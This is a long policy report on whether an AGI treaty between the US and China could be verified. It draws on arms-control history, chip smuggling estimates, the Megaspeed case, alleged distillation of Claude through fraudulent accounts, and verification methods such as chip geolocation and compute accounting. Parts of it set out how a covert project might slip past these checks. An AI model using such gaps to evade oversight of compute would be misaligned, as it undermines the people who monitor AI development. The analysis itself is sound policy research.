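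The programme used 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories were ready to begin making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and the systems to deliver them.

The Soviet Union hid much of this work inside civilian industry. This was easy because much of the equipment that grows bacteria for weapons can also make vaccines. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation set up in 1973, ran about 40 of the sites. Around half its staff worked on cures and antidotes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, so a visitor could have seen plenty of real medical research.

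The Biological Weapons Convention gave countries no right to inspect each other's facilities. Britain's draft had included on-site checks and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The Soviet Union had long refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory. The United States probably saw little reason to insist, because it considered biological weapons far less useful than nuclear ones. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

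In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the strongest evidence came only in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. By then the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for more than 14 years.

Even this did not end the programme. American and British officials raised it with the Soviet government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg found that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the programme and denied it, and that his military officials also lied to him. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and promised to close it, but left the same officials in charge. Talks on access to three military laboratories failed in 1996, and the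 laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

After November 1969, as part of an American deception, a double agent told the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme. By 2014, after interviews with former Soviet officials, Leitenberg had concluded that the false reports did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. A 2012 book he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas had suggested that the deception may have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

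It is hard to be sure, because the Soviet records he obtained date from 1986 to 1992 and contain no mention of the reports. The false information may have affected the programme's size more than its existence, since the Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since 1928. The episode also shows how hard it is to prove that a programme does not exist. Soviet spies never found a secret American weapons site but could not rule one out.

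### The missile treaty with inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them, more than twice as many as the United States.

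The two countries inspected each other closely. In the first three years, 129 American teams took part in inspections of the destruction. According to the Federation of American Scientists, up to 30 American inspectors also lived outside a factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and up to 30 Soviet inspectors lived outside one at Magna in Utah, to check vehicles leaving the gates. The National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains that Votkinsk had produced the banned SS-20 missile and still produced the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked very similar. Without inspectors at the gate, the Soviet Union might have passed off SS-20s as SS-25s.

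The treaty was also easier to accept than these numbers suggest. It did not cover missiles launched from aircraft, ships or submarines, so both countries could still hit many of the same targets. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and was willing to allow inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

The on-site inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied this and said that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. By then neither side had inspectors who could help settle the argument. President Trump also complained that China had never joined the treaty and was free to build such missiles, and the United States withdrew in August 2019.

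### Leaving lawfully

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. With weak defences, neither country could attack and expect to block the retaliation. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

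In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against missiles from terrorists or hostile states such as North Korea. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

Bush withdrew under the treaty's "supreme interests" clause, which allowed either country to leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had endangered its supreme interests. The withdrawing country had to say what those events were, but it could judge for itself whether they were serious enough. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake, but the withdrawal followed the treaty's terms.

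The INF Treaty also had a withdrawal clause, and so does the Biological Weapons Convention, which requires three months' notice. The Soviet Union could therefore have left the ban on biological weapons lawfully. It presumably cheated instead because withdrawing would have revealed its weapons program to every other country.

Lawful withdrawal can still damage trust. The day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia announced it would no longer be bound by START II, an agreement to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to the withdrawal.

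Governments would probably demand a similar clause in an AGI treaty, because few would promise to obey a limit even if it threatened their survival. But they would be most likely to use it when the treaty mattered most. A president who believed that China was close to AGI could easily call that an extraordinary event. AI can also advance much further in six months than missile defence, which takes years to build. The current American lead is roughly six months, so the notice period could decide whether a rival has time to catch up.

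### R Street's case against signing

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written the week before the Beijing summit in May 2026, concludes from this history that the United States should talk to China about AI but not sign any agreement that limits it. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that a rival can either leave a treaty openly, as Japan did, or stay in it and cheat, as the Soviet Union did. In both cases the country that keeps its word falls behind. R Street thinks an AI treaty would be especially vulnerable because AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, and because permitted research looks the same as forbidden research.

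The Japanese example is weaker than R Street suggests. R Street writes that Japan withdrew in 1934 and began unrestricted construction while its former partners remained constrained, but Japan was legally bound for two more years, and the treaty then ended for everyone on the same day. Costlow's evidence supports a milder version of the argument, because years of limits had made Congress slow to pay for new ships. But the United States might not have built a larger navy without the treaty, because Congress was already reluctant to pay for one in 1921.

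The Soviet example is good evidence that a country can cheat on a huge scale without getting caught, but weaker evidence that the treaty put the United States at a disadvantage. Washington had renounced biological weapons more than two years before it signed, so it would probably have done without them anyway. Leitenberg also found that the Soviet delivery systems could have hit Europe and China but could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. The United States still had its nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A secret lead in AGI might be much harder to offset, so R Street could be right about the danger even though its example does not show it.

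R Street discusses only two treaties, both of which failed. It leaves out the INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed missiles and could watch each other do it. These three cases are too few to show whether agreements usually fail or whether an AI agreement would work.

An AI treaty could set limits as precise as the 35,000-ton cap on battleships. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitoring those above 10²². It would also ban clusters of more than 16 advanced chips outside monitored facilities.

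Better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of compute. Ship designers also learned to do more with 10,000 tons, but AI changes much faster, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some research as well, and to check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Checking research would be much harder than counting chips, and R Street's comparison with biological weapons is strongest on this point.

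### What a good compliance record would prove

Countries keep most of their treaties. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that most breaches come from vague wording, limited resources or unexpected changes, and that few governments set out to cheat. They thought better communication and technical help would improve compliance more than punishment would.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but see a selection problem, because governments avoid signing treaties they expect to break. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes. The players may not need rehearsals, or they may have switched to easier music. A high compliance rate could likewise mean only that most treaties require little of governments.

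They therefore looked at how far treaties made countries change course. By this standard, most of the arms agreements the United States had signed since 1945 were easy to keep. The first US–Soviet limit on missile launchers, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was not building any. The next agreement, in 1979, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

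The INF Treaty and START I demanded much more; START I cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent. But Downs and colleagues point out that these agreements came as the Soviet system was changing or collapsing. A government that no longer wants to compete will keep a treaty it would have broken ten years earlier.

They also calculated how much punishment it takes to enforce a demanding agreement. In their example, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 percent and would both gain by lowering them, but each is tempted to cheat. A 5 percent cut holds if the victim of cheating retaliates for two rounds. Even if the victim retaliates forever, the countries cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts deepen.

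These percentages apply only to the tariff example, but the same pattern would be a serious problem for an AGI treaty. Stopping work on AGI would be a far greater change in policy than freezing launchers, and punishment for violations might come too late. The generally good record of treaty compliance is therefore weak evidence that the United States and China would keep such a treaty.

### What separated the outcomes

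The four treaties differed most in how easily other countries could check compliance, how much a cheater stood to gain, and whether anyone could respond.

| Treaty | Ease of checking | Gain from cheating | Ability to respond | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty | Easy to count ships, hard to weigh them | Moderate | Good, but slow in practice | Some cheating, then lawful exit |
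| Biological Weapons Convention | Very hard | Limited | Weak | Large secret violation |
| INF Treaty | Good until 2001 | Limited | Good | Both destroyed their missiles; later dispute and US exit |
| ABM Treaty | Fairly good for large radars | Low at first | Good | One major Soviet violation, then lawful US exit |

The gain from cheating does not explain these results by itself. The Soviet Union took a large legal risk for weapons that added fairly little to its nuclear arsenal, probably because it thought nobody would find out. Detecting violations is not enough to stop them either. American officials knew about some Japanese violations and did little, and Gorbachev could keep denying the biological programme because the West was not going to resume making anthrax in response.

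An AGI treaty would probably be easier to check than the ban on biological weapons in one respect, because advanced chips come from a small number of factories. Inspectors could count the chips there, much as American inspectors watched missiles leave the Soviet plant at Votkinsk. But the inspections would expose valuable secrets, and research on better algorithms could go on in ordinary offices.

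Cheating on an AGI agreement could also bring a larger gain and leave much less time to respond. Britain and the United States took more than 14 years to get strong evidence of the Soviet programme, while the response window in Gan's example is at most 12 months.

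## What the conflict over chips and copied models shows

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. Smugglers have probably brought in several hundred thousand of them anyway, and Chinese companies have rented others abroad. American developers accuse Chinese companies of copying their models through fake accounts.

The United States imposed its export controls without China's agreement, so a Chinese company that buys a smuggled chip doesn't break any promise Beijing made. Under an AGI treaty, Beijing itself would have a duty to stop the smuggling, and foreign inspectors might have the right to look for it. The record so far is therefore weak evidence of whether China would keep its word, but better evidence of how hard compute is to track, how quickly Washington acts on what it finds, and how each government interprets the other's actions.

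### How many chips smugglers have moved

An early estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers extrapolated from cases that journalists had reported and ran simulations with different guesses for the unknown numbers. If the median is right, smuggling supplied roughly a tenth of the training compute that China acquired that year.

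The latest full estimate of chip smuggling into China is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It counts in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. Every smuggled chip is diverted from a legitimate supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total at both points and combined the results. The first estimate starts from indictments and press investigations into missing chips. The second multiplies the number of vendors in China by what each is likely to sell. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, has made its own estimate.

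| Smuggled through 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from missing chips | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sellers in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The figures agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch AI's count of sellers both build on the CNAS model.

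Epoch AI's combined median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Public allegations, most of them unproven in court, add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI guesses that about a quarter of the smuggling has been discovered, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. A quarter is somewhat below the 32 percent at which cheating stops being worthwhile in Gan's example, where inspectors also have to find the project within the response window. But a large covert project would probably need many shipments, giving investigators more than one chance to notice it.

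This much uncertainty would be a serious problem for a treaty that capped compute. Epoch AI's range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, while the largest training runs that CSIS described used about 100,000 chips. But vendors in China told reporters about orders of a few hundred chips each, so much of the supply seems to be scattered among many buyers. A covert project would have to bring the chips together, which is harder to hide than the chips themselves.

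China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though the two countries could also be recording the origin and destination of the same goods differently.

Some of this evidence exists because selling the chips is legal inside China. Importers have little reason to hide servers from Chinese customs, and vendors can advertise. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. If a treaty required Beijing to ban the trade, sellers would probably become more careful, and outsiders would lose some of their best evidence.

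### Megaspeed

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of it in China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that builds data centres and rents out their computing power.

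Megaspeed began in 2015 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and took its present name in 2023. It has since bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment from Nvidia, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. Bloomberg, whose figures Epoch AI uses, found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000. Megaspeed denies breaking the law, and Epoch AI's estimate includes the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

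Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024* reports that American officials noticed unusual activity in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. They also inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Even so, a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments for eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia argued that the US Commerce Department had given it permission to ship. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* reported that when Indonesian police raided another subsidiary in 2026, they found rows of server racks with the processors gone.

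Washington confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026 and later that month added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. By then, about two years or more had passed since the first suspicion, at least twice the initial response window in Gan's example. Even then, experts disagreed about the listing's effect. McGuire argued that it would barely affect Megaspeed because it left out a provision for chips made abroad with American technology. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate rule already covers advanced chips.

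Part of the delay comes from a lack of money. CNAS calculated that smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made $140 million, while the Commerce Department's export control bureau had $55 million a year for enforcement. Enforcement is also harder because the suspected route ran through Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, where a treaty between Washington and Beijing alone would give neither government any powers.

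The case also became a spy scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing called the suspicion a groundless smear, and Nvidia soon reinstated him. Huang had been the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, so officials in Beijing took his resignation as a sign that tougher controls were coming, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

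### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent the same computing power in a foreign data centre instead of smuggling chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes Commerce Department advice that such a service fell outside export controls, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Companies that rented were therefore using a loophole, much like splitting one forbidden training run into three permitted ones.

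The Commerce Department released a rule on 16 November that closes much of the gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its main requirements:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will give companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or less than 1 percent of the chips in the largest training runs that CSIS described.
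- Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days to continue.
- Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for smuggling. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports go to the department.

The rule does not ban renting outright, because officials will judge each application separately. It also exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

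The US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had already said that they "deviate from the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", in a statement carried by Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called them economic coercion and said they ran counter to the two sides' "common understandings", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

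Neither ministry identified the understanding it had in mind. The new rule does not break the AI promises that both governments published in September. But Beijing has some basis for thinking that export controls belong to the wider truce. After trade talks in 2025, Washington suspended for a year a rule that extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by those already on them (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Because that suspension was part of a bargain, Beijing will naturally see a new control as going back on it.

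American officials see the same rule as routine. Its text calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and if Washington may keep an H100 chip out of Shanghai, it seems odd to let a Shanghai company use one remotely in Malaysia. WilmerHale, an American law firm, is less sure that the rule is routine. The Commerce Department had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had the power. The department also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement inside the administration.

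### Copying models through their answers

A company without enough chips can save some of the work of building a model by distilling a better one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese companies that distil American models without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes 13 million of them to MiniMax. In September Anthropic published a longer list in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The later figures below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

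| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | none | 3.4 million, June and July |

Anthropic traced the February accounts to particular companies through technical records, and in some cases other firms had seen the same users. Outsiders cannot easily check the attribution because the records are Anthropic's own, and Anthropic competes with all of these companies and supports export controls. But other American sources have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had harvested its models' answers, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem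 autorização* (2026) reported that on 8 September the FBI and two other US agencies named six Chinese companies that they accused of mining American models since 2024. Large-scale copying probably took place.

It is harder to tell how much the copying helped, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the resulting model improved. Anthropic believes that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American capabilities. The US State Department was more cautious in an April cable, warning that distilled models can look comparable on selected tests without matching the original's full performance. Some of the best evidence that copying matters comes from the Chinese side. A person familiar with Zhipu's plans said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten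 Chinese AI model development*. Such a delay implies that Zhipu had gained something from distillation.

Anthropic could detect the copying fairly quickly because it happened on Anthropic's own service. It found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. The accusations in February did not end the practice. The total that Anthropic reported rose from 16 million exchanges to nearly 200 million, though part of the increase may reflect better detection. The law does little to deter such copying, since American export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune. The copying mainly broke Anthropic's terms of service.

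### The argument over Kimi K3

The dispute became diplomatic in July 2026, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced public model, to develop K3. According to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, he also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, probably for training.

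Moonshot credited the model's performance to its own changes to the architecture, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation entirely unfounded. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that independent researchers saw no evidence for the distillation claim, and that some pointed to real technical innovations in the model.

Anthropic's September figures make it more likely that Moonshot was using Claude's answers in the months before the release. They are weaker evidence for Kratsios's claim about Fable. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly using Claude to answer some of its customers' questions, but most of those requests went to Opus, another Anthropic model. Moonshot could have both copied American models' answers and improved its architecture, so neither side's account rules out the other.

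The accusation about chips depends on who owned them. According to guidance that Quartz (2026) described, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence since 2023 to buy advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, so buying the servers without one would have been illegal. Renting time on someone else's servers in Thailand would probably have been lawful in July but could require a licence now.

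Bessent responded by threatening Chinese companies with financial sanctions and the Entity List. NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models* reported that the commerce ministry in Beijing accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and of threatening punishment without factual or legal grounds, and promised to respond to any real harm. Xiao adds that the ministry accused Washington of double standards. Kratsios relied on information he had not made public, and Beijing treated the lack of public evidence as proof of bad faith, so both governments could become more confident that they were right. An accusation that a country had breached an AGI treaty could easily have the same effect if it rested on secret intelligence.

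### Backdoors, and the chips China did not buy

Chinese officials also suspect that American technology gives Washington hidden access. They have raised this concern about chips as well as the reported backdoor in Claude. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence that they did.

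Some American proposals make this fear easier to understand. CNAS wants chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. An American official might consider this harmless, but a Chinese official might ask what else the software could report and whether a later update could switch the chip off. Aarne and Petrie propose chips that would report forbidden training runs. These would face the same objection even if both countries had agreed to use them.

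China has also been slow to buy the chips that Washington lets it have. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists several conditions, including tests by a third party in the United States and safeguards on remote access. By April, China had still bought no H200s, according to the US commerce secretary. Similarly, after Washington lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of that chip.

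Fear of backdoors probably doesn't fully explain Beijing's resistance to licensed Nvidia chips, because Chinese buyers paid extra for smuggled ones that could contain the same backdoors. Beijing may also have wanted to protect its own chipmakers and avoid depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off again.

The evidence on smuggling mostly describes brokers and companies making money, and none of the estimates depends on Beijing having organised the trade. But Beijing has restricted imports of the H20, a legal chip, so it could presumably do more to limit imports of smuggled chips. So far it has had no reason to enforce American law. If the smuggling continued after China had signed a treaty against it, Washington could reasonably conclude that Beijing was allowing it.

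### Leverage and trust

The new restrictions seem to hurt Chinese developers. The Business Times' sources say that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and that its next flagship might not appear until mid-2027. The source who described Zhipu's delay said the November rule could push that model back further. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that limits on remote access would have a major effect on the large training runs behind flagship releases.

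These delays could give Beijing a reason to negotiate, as McGuire hopes. The blacklist rule that Washington suspended in 2025 is a precedent for trading away a control. But pressure works as leverage only if China can do something to end it. The licence criteria that National Law Review lists for the five named countries concern American security and foreign policy, and how well each country enforces export controls. They include no relief for China in return for limits on AGI. Many supporters of the controls want to preserve the American lead, and would have little reason to give up the controls just because Beijing had agreed to a cap.

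The leverage may also be temporary. Among 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was known, CNAS found only two that had used Chinese chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek are now working with Huawei on training systems, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers too. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the level of the leading Western developers. If it can, Washington will have less to offer. It will also know less about China's compute, because it can't ask Huawei for sales records as it can Nvidia.

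The conflict has damaged trust, but the damage is easy to exaggerate, since the two governments had little trust to lose and the Shenzhen summit went ahead. The habits that the controls encourage may do more lasting harm. Smugglers have learned to move servers through third countries, and a covert project could use the same routes. Chinese officials who already see American talk of AI safety as a way to hold China back can now cite a rule that took effect on the day their president was discussing AI with Trump. Unless Washington says what would get the restrictions lifted, Beijing has a stronger reason to build its own chips than to bargain for American ones.

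## How a covert project could be detected

Inspectors checking an AGI treaty would have to verify that each country's declared data centres were doing only what their owners reported, and that neither country had a large stock of undeclared AI chips. The second task is harder because inspectors can put cameras and meters in a declared data centre, but they have to find a hidden one first.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide these jobs into four checks. Most of the group work at RAND, an American research organisation, and they interviewed 18 experts. Under the hypothetical treaty with a cap of 100 units of compute per training run, inspectors would need to confirm roughly the following:

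- Each declared model came from the training run its owner described. Otherwise a company could pass off a 300-unit model as a 90-unit one.
- Each declared model meets the treaty's other rules, for example by passing a safety test.
- The declared data centres had no time left over for an undeclared 300-unit run.
- Neither country has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could carry out such a run.

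Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so a much smaller project could escape all four checks. They also point out that a treaty can set the wrong rule. For example, inspectors might prove that a training run stayed below 100 units without learning whether the resulting model was safe.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers. The last column gives their readiness in July 2025.

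| Layer | What it observes | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A record of what each chip ran | Chips that someone has tampered with, or that lack the features | Simple versions common; versions safe from a hostile state not built |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Forbidden work that resembles declared work | Needs new devices and analysis |
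| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signs | Forbidden work with the same physical signs | Needs new devices and analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Projects with few, loyal or frightened staff | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | People who lie well | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Messages, computer networks, informants | Well-kept secrets | Already in use |

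Any layer could verify compliance by itself if it were complete, and several together would cover each other's weaknesses. If each layer had a 20 percent chance of exposing a covert project, and those chances were independent, six layers would have a 74 percent chance of exposing it. In practice the chances would not be fully independent, because a government that can frighten its engineers out of contacting inspectors can also coach them for interviews.

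The three technical layers are the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until researchers solve many problems, so a treaty signed now would rely mostly on informants, spies and simple inspections.

### Finding the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend that inspectors concentrate on tracking chips, although satellites might also spot a secret data centre. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, but a government could put a data centre in many places, and it may be able to split one training run across several small ones.

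Inspectors could begin with methods that need no new technology. They would visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Both governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

Later, chips could report their own locations. Each chip would reply to signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show how far away it could be. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds of the server's signal is at most 300 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so Scher and Thiergart think this method probably needs chips with better protection against tampering.

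Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Inspectors could start with the manufacturers' sales records, but those records may identify only the first buyer. Nvidia knew how many chips Megaspeed had bought, but counted about 50,000 fewer at Megaspeed's sites.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check how the owners use them. Scher and Thiergart call one method compute accounting. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can provide up to 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The owner declares training runs and customer services that used 7 million of those hours. Inspectors repeat random pieces of this work on other computers to see whether they get the same results.

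If one data centre's declared work checks out, 200,000 of its chip-hours remain unexplained. A forbidden run that needed 5 million chip-hours could not fit into that gap. But 25 data centres with similar gaps would have 5 million unexplained chip-hours in total, so inspectors would have to add up the gaps across the whole country.

Repeating the work is difficult because it requires the owner's code and data. Both governments would need to trust the computers that repeat it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Power meters reveal less about the code and data, but they have trouble distinguishing one kind of work from another. Inspectors might do better if the owner briefly let them see the code, so that they could learn what power use to expect from the permitted work.

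Limiting the connections between chips may be more practical. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip answering a customer's question only has to send text. A treaty could allow fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. The chips could then still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together.

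Scher and Thiergart think engineers could limit communication between chips with small changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. The limit would become less effective if developers learned to train models with less communication, which they are already trying to do for commercial reasons.

These detection methods mainly target large training runs. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, or get better answers by letting it work for longer, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a future treaty might have to cover both. Inspectors would then also have to monitor the chips that serve customers.

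### People who know about the project

A large covert project needs engineers, builders, electricians and guards, and any of them might report it. Suppose 1,000 people know the secret and each has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 63 percent.

The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for many years before a senior defector exposed it, which is a reason for caution in estimating the chance that an insider would reveal a covert AI project. People in a secret programme do not decide independently whether to speak out, because they share the same fears and often the same beliefs about the enemy. Many may not know what they are working on, and an engineer who does know could sincerely believe that the other country is cheating too.

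Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, while Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. Baker and colleagues' view seems closer to the historical record. Better lie detectors would help, but governments could also abuse them.

AI systems could provide another source of evidence about a covert project. If they did much of the research, developers could train them to refuse work that broke an international agreement. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A covert project could also train its own models without this restriction.

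Intelligence agencies can look for an undeclared site without the other country's permission, and before anyone has a treaty right to visit it. But their evidence is harder for other countries to check, and an agency may not want to reveal its methods.

### Chips that both governments could trust

Aarne and Petrie want to add tamper-resistant processors to AI chips. Deciding who makes them would be difficult, because the United States and China would each worry about a design from the other.

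Using an existing commercial design would be quickest, but chip companies hurry to release products and rarely plan for attacks by a hostile state. Even publishing a design would not easily remove suspicion. Aarne and Petrie note speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They think a new joint design would be safer, in which engineers from both countries would have to justify every choice to each other.

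If the two countries could not work together that closely, each could make its own processor to the same specification. Every AI chip would carry both, and the device would lock itself if their outputs differed. A backdoor in the Chinese processor would be useless unless the American processor had the same flaw. The two processors would sit inside nested protective cases, one made by each side. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the added cost from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent, though these numbers are only an illustration.

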